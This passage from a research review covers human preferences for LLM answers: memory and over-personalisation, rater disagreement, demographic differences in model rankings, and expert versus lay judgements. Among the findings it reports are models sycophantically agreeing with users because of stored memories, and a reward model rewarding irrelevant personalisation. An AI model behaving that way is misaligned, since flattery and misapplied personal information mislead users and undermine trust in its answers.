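The researchers tested the regression on participants whose choices weren't used to fit it. It predicted 72.8% of strong preferences with all the features, 67.0% with only the features of the answers, such as length and headings, and 62.5% with only the memory features. Adding the memory features to the answer features therefore gave about 17 more correct predictions out of 291.

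The researchers compare these figures with a baseline of 55.0%, the accuracy of always choosing the answer without memory. A harder baseline would be to always choose the answer with memory for GPT and Claude and never for Gemini, which would be right in 187 of the 291 pairs, or 64.3%. The memory features alone don't reach that accuracy. The full regression does, but most of its advantage comes from the GPT pairs, where it scored 66.0% against a baseline of 51.8%. It beat the baseline by about six pairs for Gemini and three for Claude.

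LLM judges did worse. GPT-5.2, given the query, the memories and both answers, matched 58.1% of people's choices. It chose the answer with memory 67.2% of the time when its verdicts from both presentation orders were combined, compared with 45.0% for the participants. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 chose that answer 81.1% of the time when given the memories, but only 19.6% without them. It seems to have scored answers higher for matching the stored information, whether or not the user wanted it used. Training an assistant with such a judge would push it towards more personalisation than people like.

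### The same people, three days later

Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again after three days and gave the same verdict on 51 (68.0%). With so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and it would be wider if some participants were much more consistent than others.

People evidently didn't have a fixed preference between two answers even when they knew what they had meant by the query. Some pairs may have been close to a tie, and a user's needs can change in three days. For example, someone whose presentation is over no longer needs to plan it. Unstable judgements are a wider problem in preference research, but here they can't come from misreading another person's intentions.

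The researchers say their regression's accuracy of 72.8% approaches the test-retest consistency, which they put at 73.9%. The regression is probably further from its limit than this comparison suggests. Suppose people choose between two options, and each judgement matches their settled preference 80% of the time. Two judgements will then agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either one can depart from that preference. But a predictor that knew the settled preference would match a single judgement 80% of the time. By the same reasoning, a consistency of 73.9% would allow about 85% accuracy, so the 12 features may miss some of what people want.

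### Over-personalisation

Researchers use the term "over-personalisation" for the excessive or inappropriate use of personal information. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, argue that an answer should fit the user's present intent rather than the stored memory. In their example, a user who likes strongly rhythmic music asks for audio to help them sleep. A model that applies the stored preference recommends fast tracks, which match the user's profile but don't help them sleep.

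Feng and colleagues sort user preferences into those a model should ignore, those it should use to support general suggestions, and those that should dominate the answer. When the right choice was to ignore a preference, human annotators recognised this 86% of the time. Four language models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though their prompt told them to judge whether each memory applied. GPT-5, the newest of the four, did so 12% of the time.

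Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, count irrelevant personal references, repetitive answers and sycophancy as over-personalisation. Adding memory lowered the models' scores by 26.2% to 61.1%. Part of this drop was inevitable, because on questions unrelated to the user's interests the test penalises unnecessary personal references, which a model without memory can hardly make. On these questions, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.94 out of 100 without memory, 77.61 with a simple system that looked up past conversations, and between 38 and 48 with more elaborate memory systems. The gap between the simple and elaborate systems is more informative than the drop from no memory, because all of those systems had personal information to misuse.

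*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports still higher failure rates. Across 18 models, the median was 53% for bringing memories into unrelated subjects and 97% for agreeing too readily with the user because of those memories. These rates don't estimate how often the failures happen in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and queries that trigger them. The benchmark also includes 100 queries for which memory is necessary or helpful, so a model can't do well overall by ignoring its memories.

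All three benchmarks rely on researchers' definitions of a good answer, which users may not share. Users may well enjoy an answer that flatters their beliefs, even though *PersistBench* counts it as a failure. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead records what people preferred, but a preferred answer could still be sycophantic. The two kinds of evidence agree most clearly about the use of irrelevant memories, which the benchmarks count as an error and users tend not to reward.

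### Why a stored preference is not an instruction

If a user writes "no meat" in a prompt, the model has an explicit constraint to check its answer against. A note that the user is vegetarian is weaker evidence of what they want. It probably applies to a request for dinner ideas, but perhaps not to a request for a menu for 20 guests. A note that the user is most productive at noon is even weaker evidence, because it records a habit that the user may never have wanted to affect their plans.

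Under this report's definitions, applying such a note is an attempt at goal-addressing. It makes an answer more helpful if the model has guessed correctly what the user needs now. If the guess is wrong, the answer can't be justified as following instructions, because there was no instruction to follow.

Users could settle some of this by saying how they want their information used. The profile in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has a field for this, with options ranging from using the information only on request to using it across contexts. *Controllable Memory Usage* (2026) goes further and has the model follow a user's stated preference for how much an answer should depend on memory. This gives the model an instruction where it would otherwise have to guess, although it still has to work out which memories are relevant.

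### Judging code for somebody else

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens when raters know about the user but are not that user. This was part of *From Feelings to Metrics*, their study of "vibe-testing", in which people try models on their own tasks and judge the answers by their own standards. Of the 51 mostly technical volunteers they surveyed, 82% had done this. The volunteers' most common criteria were correctness (92%), clarity (59%) and fit with their workflow (41%). An outsider can test whether code runs, but will find it harder to judge whether it suits the user's way of working.

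The researchers wrote four user descriptions, ranging from a beginner who wants clear explanations to an advanced developer who wants concise code. A language model rewrote standard coding problems as each user might have asked them. LLM judges then compared answers from each user's point of view.

| GPT-5.1's win rate against GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | Advanced developer |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 3% | 91% |
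| Neutral paraphrase | 6% | 93% |
| One to three personal words added | 16% | 84% |
| Fully personalised problem | 77% | 58% |

The judges knew who the user was in every condition, but the models learned this only from the personalised problems. GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions by default, which didn't suit the beginner. It came out behind in the first condition, where the prompt didn't state what the beginner needed, but usually won in the last, where the prompt asked for it explicitly. The judges were LLMs, so the size of this change may not reflect what real beginners would prefer.

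Six graduate students checked a sample of 32 comparisons, each judging 12 of them on behalf of a beginner or an advanced developer. They agreed with one another 94.4% of the time on the original problems but only 40.0% of the time on the personalised ones, where agreement corrected for chance was −0.17, slightly worse than chance. The LLM judges agreed on all the personalised items, but the researchers had selected items on which at least two of the three judges agreed.

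Only eight of the 32 comparisons used personalised problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call those results inconclusive. Their interviews with the students are more useful than the percentage. The students found the task exhausting and admitted skimming some of the longest answers. Even with a detailed description of what the user wanted, they struggled to tell whether an answer satisfied technical requests that they didn't share or fully understand, such as a particular analysis of an algorithm's efficiency.

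## How far the findings hold for other people and settings

If six students struggle to stand in for one user whose wishes they have in writing, a pool of annotators may poorly represent everyone who uses a language model. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) examined how preferences differ between groups of people, as part of the HUMAINE project. They work at Prolific, which recruits study participants, so they could fill quotas for particular groups. They collected judgements of 28 models from 23,404 people in the US and UK.

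HUMAINE participants chose their own subject and wrote at least three messages, each sent to two unnamed models at once. They then picked the better model, or declared a tie, on four dimensions and overall. Like Chatbot Arena voters, they knew what they wanted from the conversation, but HUMAINE also recorded their age, ethnicity and politics.

### How 30 ratings became four dimensions

The dimensions came from a pilot study with a sample of 514 people that matched the US population on age, sex, ethnicity and politics. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals around dietary restrictions, using a different model for each. They rated their experience on 30 scales, including usefulness, accuracy, tone, flexibility and transparency.

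The researchers then used factor analysis, which groups scales whose scores rise and fall together, on the assumption that they share an underlying quality. They settled on four groups:

- core task performance and reasoning
- communication style and presentation
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness
- trust, ethics and safety

Petrova and colleagues had also tried a five-factor version that separated task effectiveness from reasoning and understanding. The estimated correlation between the two was 1.006, above the largest possible value of 1, so the ratings gave no basis for treating them as different qualities. They conclude that participants don't seem to make fine distinctions between many of the qualities on the form.

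If people barely distinguish a model's effectiveness from its understanding, they may not distinguish usefulness from compliance either. The pilot can't show whether this is true, because none of its 30 scales covered stated constraints, even though one task included dietary restrictions. People who rate one conversation on 30 scales may also give similar scores out of general approval or fatigue, which would make distinct qualities look like one.

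### Separating age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE fits age, ethnicity and politics together, which in effect compares younger and older people with the same politics and ethnicity. A simple count by party could mislead. If younger people liked a certain model and also tended to vote Democrat, the count would show Democrats liking the model, even if politics had nothing to do with it.

The statistical model extends the Bradley-Terry model behind Chatbot Arena's ranking. For a rater comparing models A and B, it calculates A's advantage as:

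η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B)/√3

Here θ is a language model's general score, and u is the sum of three adjustments to it, one each for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined adjustment on the same scale as a single one. The advantage then gives the chance of each verdict:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

The number ν measures how readily people call a tie, and each dimension has its own value. When two models are evenly matched, people call a tie 10% of the time if ν is 0.22 and 65% of the time if it is 3.7.

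The hierarchical model estimates how much each characteristic matters in general and uses this to stabilize the estimates for individual groups. If a group has few comparisons, its adjustments stay close to zero unless the evidence is strong. The researchers also weight the results to match census figures.

All this assumes that the adjustments can be added together, so that being over 55 has the same effect whatever a person's politics. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on tie rates. Particular combinations of age and politics explained 7.0% of the variation in tie rates between groups in the US, but 35.2% in the UK. Combinations of politics and ethnicity explained 49.7% in the UK, although one of those groups had only 26 observations. The check didn't cover which model people preferred, so the age results for the UK deserve a little more caution than those for the US.

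### Rankings shift most with age

A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places within a political group and 1.3 within an ethnic group. Some of these shifts are due to chance, especially lower in the ranking, where many scores are too close to tell apart. But there are fewer age groups than ethnic or political ones, so each should contain more people and be less affected by chance.

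The rank of Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, varied with people's age. It came first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth in the US and tenth in the UK among those aged 55 and over. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the overall winner, did better with older people.

These shifts don't show which qualities each group weighs more heavily. Across all participants, Magistral ranked second for fluidity, seventh for core task performance and twelfth for trust. Younger people may therefore care more about a smooth conversation, but they may also have asked about subjects that suited Magistral, or noticed different things in the same answers. Finding out would require fitting weights for the four dimensions separately in each age group. The public dataset makes this possible, but the analysis still wouldn't give a weight for compliance.

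Participants called a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become equally safe, or that ordinary conversations give people little chance to judge safety. Either way, safety can't have decided many of the participants' overall choices, much as in the ELOQUENT data.

People called ties on core task performance in 32% of comparisons in the youngest group and 39% in the oldest, but they called ties on the overall winner in only 9.7% and 12.5%. So in at least 22% of the youngest group's comparisons and 26% of the oldest group's, people picked an overall winner after judging the two models equal at the task. Something other than task performance must have decided those choices. It could have been communication style, since people of all ages called ties on it only 17% to 20% of the time.

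### Why people in the same pool disagree

Differences between age groups explain only some disagreement, because annotators hired for the same job and given the same guidelines also often disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the causes in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs, each judged by four annotators. They restored the pairs that HelpSteer2's creators had dropped because annotators disagreed too much.

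The researchers counted a pair of answers as divisive if annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference. By this standard, 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive. HelpSteer2's detailed guidelines may have lowered its figure, but the comparison is rough because the researchers inferred HelpSteer2 preferences from separate ratings of each answer.

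The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 divisive pairs in each dataset. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
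| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, inventions or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than careless annotation. They agreed only moderately with each other on the causes (0.59 and 0.58, corrected for chance), so the exact share of disagreement due to each cause is uncertain.

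Verbosity is the most common cause in both datasets. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers are 356 and 53 words long. One annotator may choose the long answer because it seems to raise useful considerations, while another may see the same text as padding. Both may be trying to pick the more helpful answer.

The weights fitted to length and detail in earlier sections average over people with opposite tastes. If 60% of annotators always chose the longer answer and 40% always chose the shorter one, the longer answer would win 60% of the time. The fitted weight would be 0.41, which looks like a mild preference for length, although none of these people has a mild preference.

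Underspecified prompts cause disagreement about what the user wanted. When a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described itself as a robust and scalable database, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. Both followed the instruction under some interpretation, so a rule that puts instruction compliance first wouldn't determine which answer is better.

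None of the ten causes of disagreement involves a stated constraint. Annotators may seldom disagree when an answer clearly breaks one, which would fit the relatively high agreement on constraints in IF-RewardBench. Or few of these prompts may have contained constraints.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave the winning answer about as large a lead when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. A language model trained on those scores would learn the majority's taste in length and format as if everyone shared it.

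### Different weights or different perceptions

Two annotators can prefer different answers because they value the same qualities differently, or because they disagree about which answer has them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on this from MultiPref, whose annotators also compared the answers on separate criteria. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, lists these criteria as helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness.

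Pan and colleagues used a rule that picks an answer if it scores higher than the other on at least one criterion and lower on none. The rule needs no weights because the criteria don't conflict in such cases. Its picks contradicted an annotator's overall choice in 0.6% of comparisons when it used that annotator's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average of other annotators' scores for the same pair. Using a single other annotator's scores produced a similar rise, so averaging wasn't the cause.

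Annotators who weighed every criterion identically would still often disagree, because they score the answers differently. This makes it harder to infer a group's priorities from its choices. If older users prefer another model, for instance, they may find it more accurate rather than care more about accuracy.

The near-perfect match with people's own scores could also arise because annotators decide which answer they like and then score the criteria to fit, as Hosking and colleagues suspected of their crowdworkers. In that case, the criterion scores would differ between annotators because their preferences did. The analysis also deliberately leaves out weights, so it can't show how much people differ when an answer is better on one criterion and worse on another.

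### What changes with the task format

Some of the studies above asked people to choose between two answers, and others had people rate each answer alone. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether the two formats give the same results. They took 720 pairs from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three annotators from a graduate computer science course judged the pairs in both formats at different times, with two people judging each pair. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined.

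Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was similar in the two formats, at 0.48 for single ratings and 0.43 for choices that included a strength of preference. Dsouza and Kovatchev therefore found no support for the common belief that people compare answers more reliably than they rate them.

Annotators' verdicts often changed between rating answers and choosing between them directly. The researchers converted each annotator's two ratings into a preference and compared it with the same person's direct choice. The two matched 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer. On the finer scale that includes strength of preference, the correlation was 0.55. Only about a quarter of the most contested pairs in one format were also among the most contested in the other.

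Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. They have good reason to, since a person who sees one answer can't tell what a fuller answer would have included. But each annotator used each format only once per pair, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the mismatch. In the study of personalised answers, people repeated only 68.0% of their choices even when the format stayed the same.

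The researchers also used language models as annotators on the same data. The models' choices correlated moderately with people's, but the models and the people agreed little on how much better the chosen answer was. The models tended to agree with one another more than the people did, so high agreement between LLM judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

Weights fitted to ratings of single answers may not hold when people compare two answers side by side, and vice versa. Kamoda and colleagues, for example, fitted their weights for factuality and amount of information to ratings of single answers.

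### Supplying what a vague request leaves out

Many disagreements start with a prompt that leaves out something the rater needs to know. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters get that information. Their starting example is "Is coffee good for you?", where a good answer depends on whether the user has high blood pressure.

The 3,580 requests came from five datasets used to test language models. Three models all labelled 1,881 of these as needing more context. The models then wrote about nine follow-up questions per request, with possible answers, on matters such as the user's expertise and the length or format they wanted. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

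Raters recruited through Prolific then compared answers from three pairs of models in one of three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters saw any context. In the second, only the raters saw context, and in the third, both did. Three raters judged each of 100 examples for each pair of models in each setting.

| Share of raters who chose the majority verdict | No context | Raters see context | Models and raters see context |
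|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

Agreement rose every time, but only the increase from 66.0% to 74.7% was statistically significant. Malaviya and colleagues also report agreement of 77% to 83% when one answer met more of the follow-up requirements than the other. That would support the idea that people agree more about compliance than about general quality. However, they describe these figures as human judgements but print them beside the baseline figures for LLM judges, so it isn't clear whose agreement they measured.

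Context also reversed some results. Without context, raters preferred Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-4o by 49% to 40%, but they preferred GPT-4o by 53% to 33% when both they and the models had context. The preference between Gemma and Jamba also reversed. When only the raters had context, the model preferred without context stayed ahead in all three pairs. The reversals therefore seem to come mainly from the models writing different answers, and less from raters judging the same answers differently.

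When people and LLM judges had context, their reasons shifted by 5 to 7 percentage points from surface qualities, such as style, tone and length, to content, such as relevance and completeness. For the human raters, the procedure may explain some of this shift, because those with context had to mark whether each answer met each requirement before choosing.

Whether a quality counts as helpfulness or compliance also depends on context. A short answer is helpful when the user wants brevity but hasn't asked for it, and becomes a matter of compliance once the user specifies "one paragraph" in a follow-up answer. Some of what counts as helpfulness in a dataset of vague prompts will therefore count as compliance in a dataset of detailed prompts, even if the users want the same things.

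### Whom the default answers suit

When a request is vague, a model has to assume something about the user. To find out what GPT-4o assumes, Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's answers to vague requests would be to different kinds of user. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the subject better than experts. They also appeared to suit Western users, people with middle to high incomes, and young and middle-aged adults better than others.

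People rated a sample of 75 requests using the same method as Gemini. Their ratings correlated with Gemini's at 0.65 for age, 0.53 for culture and 0.28 for economic situation. The finding about economic situation is therefore the least certain, and Malaviya and colleagues say all of these results need stronger human evidence.

If the findings hold up, the users least satisfied by default answers have the most reason to state their requirements. An expert, for example, has to ask for technical depth that a beginner wouldn't want. These users might give more weight to compliance because they depend on it more, though nobody has tested this.

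### Judgements that change without a new format

Two kinds of data support Ghafouri and colleagues' argument that people construct preferences on the spot. One is ratings of how harmful a prompt is, which do not directly measure preferences between answers.

The harm ratings come from PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings each person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of these comparisons, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

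The less consistent raters also differed systematically from the others, giving harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a researcher couldn't avoid it by recruiting a different kind of person.

The other data are closer to preference because they are scores that PRISM participants gave to answers. In 136 (19.9%) of the 683 cases where one person scored nearly identical exchanges more than once, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person said "Hello", received the same greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. However, PRISM participants scored several answers at once, so the same greeting could deserve a different score beside different alternatives. People also have little reason to care about a greeting, so the result doesn't show that their scores would vary as much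 for a report they needed for work.

Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Repeating the judgements wouldn't reveal this, because each annotator could apply their own meaning consistently. If two groups then appear to give helpfulness different weights, they may instead understand the word differently.

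### Experts and lay raters

Experts notice things that other people miss, so they may choose answers for different reasons. The best-known comparison, *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), is now old. Xu, Song and colleagues hired experts in seven fields, including biology, law and history, to compare long answers to questions from Reddit. Some answers came from people and others from GPT-3. The experts spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify their choice.

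The researchers coded 50 of the experts' justifications and 50 by crowdworkers from WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on answering questions with web sources. The experts mentioned factuality 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Completeness decided 12 of the experts' choices and 6 of the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers were much more likely to base their choice on conciseness or specific details. For both groups, the most common deciding factor was how easy the answer was to understand.

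The two groups judged different questions, and the experts' justifications were about three times as long, which gave them more room to mention any given quality. But length can't explain why the crowdworkers cited conciseness and specificity more often. Xu and colleagues point out that people can judge these two qualities without knowing the subject, whereas they need some expertise to notice, for example, that an answer has left out a cause of baldness.

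In these results, what this report calls helpfulness covers two different preferences. Experts seem to reward accuracy and coverage, while lay raters seem to reward visible detail, though both could say they chose the more helpful answer. The study doesn't show how either group treats explicit constraints, because few of the questions included any.

Experts also disagreed with one another. Their agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history, and Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different properties. Hiring experts therefore doesn't produce a single correct set of weights for those properties.

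*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) offers newer evidence from a very different task, emotional support. Experts and crowdworkers labelled replies to people who were sharing their troubles. In 48% of the conversations where experts found a reply dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought it validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. In another dataset, crowdworkers saw a strong attempt to put the person's experience into words in 50% of conversations, while experts saw one in 20%. These are labels rather than preferences, but they suggest that experts and lay people can perceive the same reply differently before either decides how much empathy matters.

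MultiPref would allow a better comparison than any of these. According to *ResponseRank*, two of the four annotators for each pair had a graduate degree in the relevant subject and the other two were ordinary crowdworkers, so researchers could fit separate weights for the two groups on the same answers.

### Raters beyond the US and UK

HUMAINE covers two English-speaking countries. For PRISM, the source of several earlier results, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good.

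Before the conversations, participants rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness all averaged between 86 and 89, with fairly little variation. Participants disagreed much more about how important it was for a model to reflect their own values, and that rating averaged 54. But these ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons people later gave for choosing particular answers. So when everyone in a survey calls helpfulness important, we learn little about what will decide their choices.

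Kirk and colleagues found, as in HUMAINE, that the ranking of models depended on who judged them. One of Meta's Llama models fell seven places among participants from Asia, a Mistral model rose seven among those from Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 fell four among those from the US. Some of these shifts could be chance, because samples of 100 people produced noisy rankings and most of the study's regions include few countries.

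How well a model ranked also depended on the subject of the conversation. Zephyr, a small open model, did well when people discussed something controversial but not when they talked about whatever they liked, and Anthropic's Claude 2 showed the reverse. Different groups also tended to raise different subjects, with older people, for example, asking more about elections and travel. So a gap between two groups' rankings can come partly from what they chose to talk about.

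PRISM provides little evidence about depth because the researchers instructed every model to answer in 50 words or fewer, so that length wouldn't distort preferences. Even so, people gave higher scores to longer answers and lower scores to refusals. The participants didn't set the limit, so their scores don't show whether they would enforce one of their own. All the measured features of an answer together explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

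PRISM includes only English speakers, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) used nationally representative samples, with 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, each with four answers, in a local language and chose the answer they preferred.

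Three of the four answers people chose from were meant to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Choices varied widely within every country, so a country's average would describe many of its people badly. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences. Traditional values and values that put economic and physical security first were each missing from 60% to 80% of the sets of four answers a model generated.

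Zhang, Milli and colleagues studied values, but the problem they identified applies to any quality. People can't express a preference for something that no answer offers. If a dataset contains no answer that is both compliant and full, we can't tell from its votes how many people would have chosen one.

There is little evidence on compliance in languages other than English. In *IndoPref* (2025), two groups of native Indonesian speakers scored answers on fluency and on relevance, defined as how well an answer addresses the intent of the prompt. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. This fits the pattern in English, where people agree more about whether an answer does the task than about how good it is in other ways. For the multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues told annotators to penalise answers in the wrong language,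 so the annotators' choices can't show how much they would have minded such answers without that rule.

### What to check before applying a result elsewhere

Anyone applying one of these findings to their own product or users needs to compare the original study with their setting on at least five points.

| Point to compare | What to find out | How a difference could change the result |
|---|---|---|
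| Raters | Their age, expertise and language, and whether they wrote the prompts | Lay raters may miss errors or omissions that experts would notice, and outsiders may not know what a limit is for |
| Prompts | The subjects, how vague the requests are, and how many state constraints | Vague requests leave more to helpfulness, and detailed ones give compliance more to decide |
| Guidelines | Whether raters used their own standards or a fixed order of priorities | A fixed order can produce the very preference that it seems to reveal |
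| Models | Their age, their usual length and format, and how often they fail at the task | Newer models may rarely make the mistakes that decided older comparisons |
| Differences in compliance | The share of pairs in which one answer complied better than the other | If the answers rarely differ, compliance will explain few choices even if people care about it a great deal |

The second and third points can even reverse an effect. Jokes and refusals, for example, help an answer in some datasets and hurt it in others.

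Few studies report the last figure, although it is the easiest to correct for. Suppose the compliant answer wins 70% of the time, 20 points above chance, when two answers differ on a constraint. Li and colleagues found constraints in 27% of their Chatbot Arena requests. If the answers differ on a third of those, compliance accounts for about 18 choices per 1,000 beyond chance (0.27 × ⅓ × 0.20 × 1,000). If a tool puts a word limit in every prompt and the answers again differ a third of the time, the same preference accounts for about 67 per 1,000.

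This calculation assumes that the new users would also choose the compliant answer 70% of the time. The surest way to check is to show them pairs of answers to their own requests, where only one answer in each pair obeys the constraint. With 100 such pairs from different people, a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish a clear preference for compliance from indifference.
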